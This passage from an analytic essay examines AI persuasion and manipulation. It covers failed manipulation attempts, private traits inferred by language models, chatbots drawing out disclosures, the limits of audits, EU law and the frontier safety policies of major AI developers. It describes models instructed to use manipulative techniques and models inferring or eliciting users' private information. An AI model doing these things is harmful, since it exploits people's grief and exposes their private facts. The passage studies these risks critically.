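A persuader can also damage someone's reasoning without changing their decision. The letter might leave Helen unable to think clearly about screening for a week before she decides against it, as she would have done without the letter. A trial would show no effect on attendance, even though she had suffered a process harm.

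Another objection is that the theory gives little practical guidance. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that honest persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming a client about their body. If much ordinary persuasion is slightly manipulative, calling each instance a wrong does not show which deserve attention. A *pro tanto* wrong can also be trivial, or the benefits can outweigh it. Some people might defend the letter about Helen's husband if it saved enough lives.

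The choice between these views affects how to read experiments. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, telling the model to manipulate people more than tripled the share of its replies containing manipulative techniques, but hardly changed the model's effect on people. The instructions made the model's behaviour much worse if attempts count, but made little difference if only outcomes do.

The case for counting failed attempts as harms is convincing, as long as they aren't considered as bad as successful ones. If a company's model sent a million people messages that played on their grief, and none of them were persuaded, the company would still have treated those people badly. The case is much weaker for a reply that is only a little too enthusiastic.

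### Private facts inferred from text

A persuader who tailors messages needs information about people, and collecting it can wrong them before anyone has written a message. A language model can infer much of this information. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, cites research in which models worked out people's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. *Beyond PII* (2025) adds age, income and sex, and notes that language models have made such inferences more accurate and easier to make on a large scale. If Helen complained to a chatbot about her early shifts and the roadworks near the depot, the chatbot might infer her job and her city.

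*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested this ability by asking models to read invented comments and guess a particular trait of each writer. It measured how often the correct answer was the model's first guess and how often it was among the first three.

*InferPriv* (2026) sets a harder task. A model gets a single outgoing message and up to three guesses at a private attribute of its writer. It is not told why the person wrote the message or given a list of possible answers. Practical requests do not count as private attributes. If Helen's assistant emailed her manager to ask for Thursday off and a week without heavy lifting, the model might score for guessing that she was having a biopsy, but not for guessing that she needed Thursday off.

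Accuracy figures from such tests can mislead. If a trait has five equally common values, such as five age bands, random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time with one guess and 60 per cent of the time with three different guesses. If a trait is rare, a model can be accurate overall and still wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 users have a certain illness, and a model identifies 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is about 95 per cent, but it flags 90 people who have the illness and 495 who don't.

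If an employer or insurer saw the result, both groups could suffer without anyone having been persuaded of anything. The 90 would lose their privacy, and the 495 might be turned down for a job because of an illness they never had.

Few real-world data sets are available for studying inference, according to *Beyond PII*. Invented comments may contain clearer clues than real messages, or miss clues found only in real ones. *Position* calculates that this kind of inference accounts for only 5.8 per cent of published work on the privacy of language models, and much of that work concerns older techniques.

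### Private facts that people volunteer

A model can also get people to say more about themselves. *Beyond PII* cites research suggesting that a chatbot's humanlike manner and persuasiveness make users more likely to reveal more than they intend. In the five-day trial of personalised advice, disclosures grew faster when the model remembered earlier conversations, although nobody had designed it to extract information.

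A company that wanted personal details could instruct its chatbot to ask for them. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly assigning people to use the chatbot with or without this instruction and counting the details they revealed. They would also need to ask people afterwards what they thought they had revealed, because telling a chatbot about an illness to get better advice is a reasonable exchange only when people notice the questions and choose to answer.

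*Beyond PII* describes browser extensions that highlight personal details so that users can remove them before sending a message. These should help with names and addresses. They are less likely to prevent personal details from being inferred from mentions of things like roadworks or early shifts, because each mention looks harmless.

The small gain from tailoring makes profiling harder to justify. In the earlier example of 10 million people, a gain of 0.43 points led about 69,000 of them to act differently. The persuader would need to profile all 10 million to achieve that, so more than 99 per cent of them would lose some privacy without changing what they did.

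### Loss of public scrutiny

A false claim can be harder to catch when a clinic sends each person a different letter, because it may appear in only a few of them. When everyone gets the same letter, any doctor who receives a copy can find the mistake and tell the other recipients.

Suppose a regulator reads a random sample of *n* messages, and a false claim appears in a share *p* of all messages. The chance of finding it is

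1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A regulator needs to read only one message to find a claim that appears in all of them. If the claim appears in one message in 1,000, reading 500 messages gives a 39 per cent chance of finding it, and a 95 per cent chance requires reading about 3,000. Among 10 million readers, that claim would still reach 10,000 people.

Traditional tailoring systems mostly avoided this problem because a regulator could read every passage in their libraries. A language model may express the same false claim in many ways, which also makes the claim harder to search for.

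Claims also become harder to answer. A political party can see an opponent's poster and reply to it, but it won't know what a chatbot told one voter in private unless that voter repeats it.

All this is plausible but mostly conjecture. The calculation shows that rare claims are harder to find in a random sample, but not that false claims last longer or deceive more people when messages are personalised. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly journalists corrected false claims in advertisements shown to everyone and in those shown to small groups.

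Conversations with a model leave a complete record, unlike those with a canvasser on a doorstep. Hackenburg and colleagues had the transcripts, so they could check whether their models' claims were accurate. A company can use another model to search millions of its own conversations in the same way. Outsiders usually have no access to these conversations, so they must rely on the company to search them and publish what it finds. El-Sayed and colleagues argue for governing AI persuasion cautiously, partly because no human reviews most conversations.

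### What European law prohibits

One European Union law restricts manipulation according to the harm it causes, and another restricts the use of personal data regardless of its effect.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, including those that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only if a system causes significant harm or is likely to. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if the system also impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

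The letter about Helen's dead husband would probably be lawful under this article even if an AI system had written it, since a mammogram is unlikely to do her significant harm. A chatbot that used her grief to talk her out of cancer treatment would be a much clearer violation. Regulators can act before anyone is hurt, because likely harm is enough, but they must show how the harm would come about. This is difficult if a system has only a slight effect on each of millions of people.

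The ban remains in force in December 2026, although the EU has amended the Act. EU legislators adopted the changes on 8 July, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the new law, explains that the amendments delayed obligations for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months but did not withdraw any rule already in force. The amendments also added two prohibitions to Article 5, and these have applied since 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

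The EU's regulation on political advertising, which began to apply in full in October 2025, lets advertisers use personal data to target people online only if those people supplied the data and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It also prohibits profiling that uses sensitive information such as health, religion or political opinions. Breaking these rules is illegal even if the advertisement persuades nobody.

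This regulation protects people from profiling more than from persuasion. A manipulative advertisement that is the same for everyone needs no personal data, and models can change opinions without such data. The regulation also covers only political advertising, so it would not apply to a chatbot that discussed mammograms with Helen.

### How AI companies treat manipulation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish documents explaining how they manage severe risks from their models. Of the three, only Google sets a threshold for manipulation in its main voluntary framework.

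Google DeepMind (2025) introduced this threshold in September 2025. In the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Google would then have to document why the remaining risk was acceptable before releasing the model to the public. Google describes the threshold as exploratory.

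A model that made millions of unsuccessful attempts at manipulation would not reach this threshold. Google also has a lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers significant but not severe harm, but it has no lower threshold for manipulation. Its researchers take a broader view than the one in its framework. Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques as well as whether the techniques worked.

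By contrast, OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, its main voluntary policy on severe risks. It said it would instead use rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

One expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) called this decision a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Another thought it reasonable to deal with the problem through terms of service, because persuasion is difficult to test before release and harder to define than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

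OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, covers harmful manipulation. It sets risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI thinks it can address manipulation better by monitoring how people use its models after release. The framework's examples of severe harm include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses. An influence campaign that shifted many people slightly would be hard to measure against these thresholds.

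OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company will not allow people to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The rule does not require the manipulation to succeed, so a campaign that tried and failed to manipulate voters would still break it.

The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not the use of models to persuade or manipulate the public. Manipulation appears in the policy mainly as a sign that a model might be working against its developers or users. Anthropic states on its transparency page, updated in July 2026, that it assesses harmful manipulation under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. When Anthropic announced that document in December 2025, its list of risks did not include manipulation.

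OpenAI and Anthropic both cover manipulation in the documents they wrote to satisfy regulators, but leave it out of the main thresholds they set voluntarily. This suggests that regulation has done more than voluntary policy to keep manipulation among the risks they address.

Monitoring a model after release can reveal a group of accounts using it to write propaganda. It is less useful for preventing the model from exploiting its own users' grief, because the company notices only after the model has done it. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also look for manipulative techniques before release, when they can observe a model's behaviour reliably but can't yet know its effects on the public. A developer could use such tests to limit how often a model tries to manipulate people, without having to show that any attempt would succeed.
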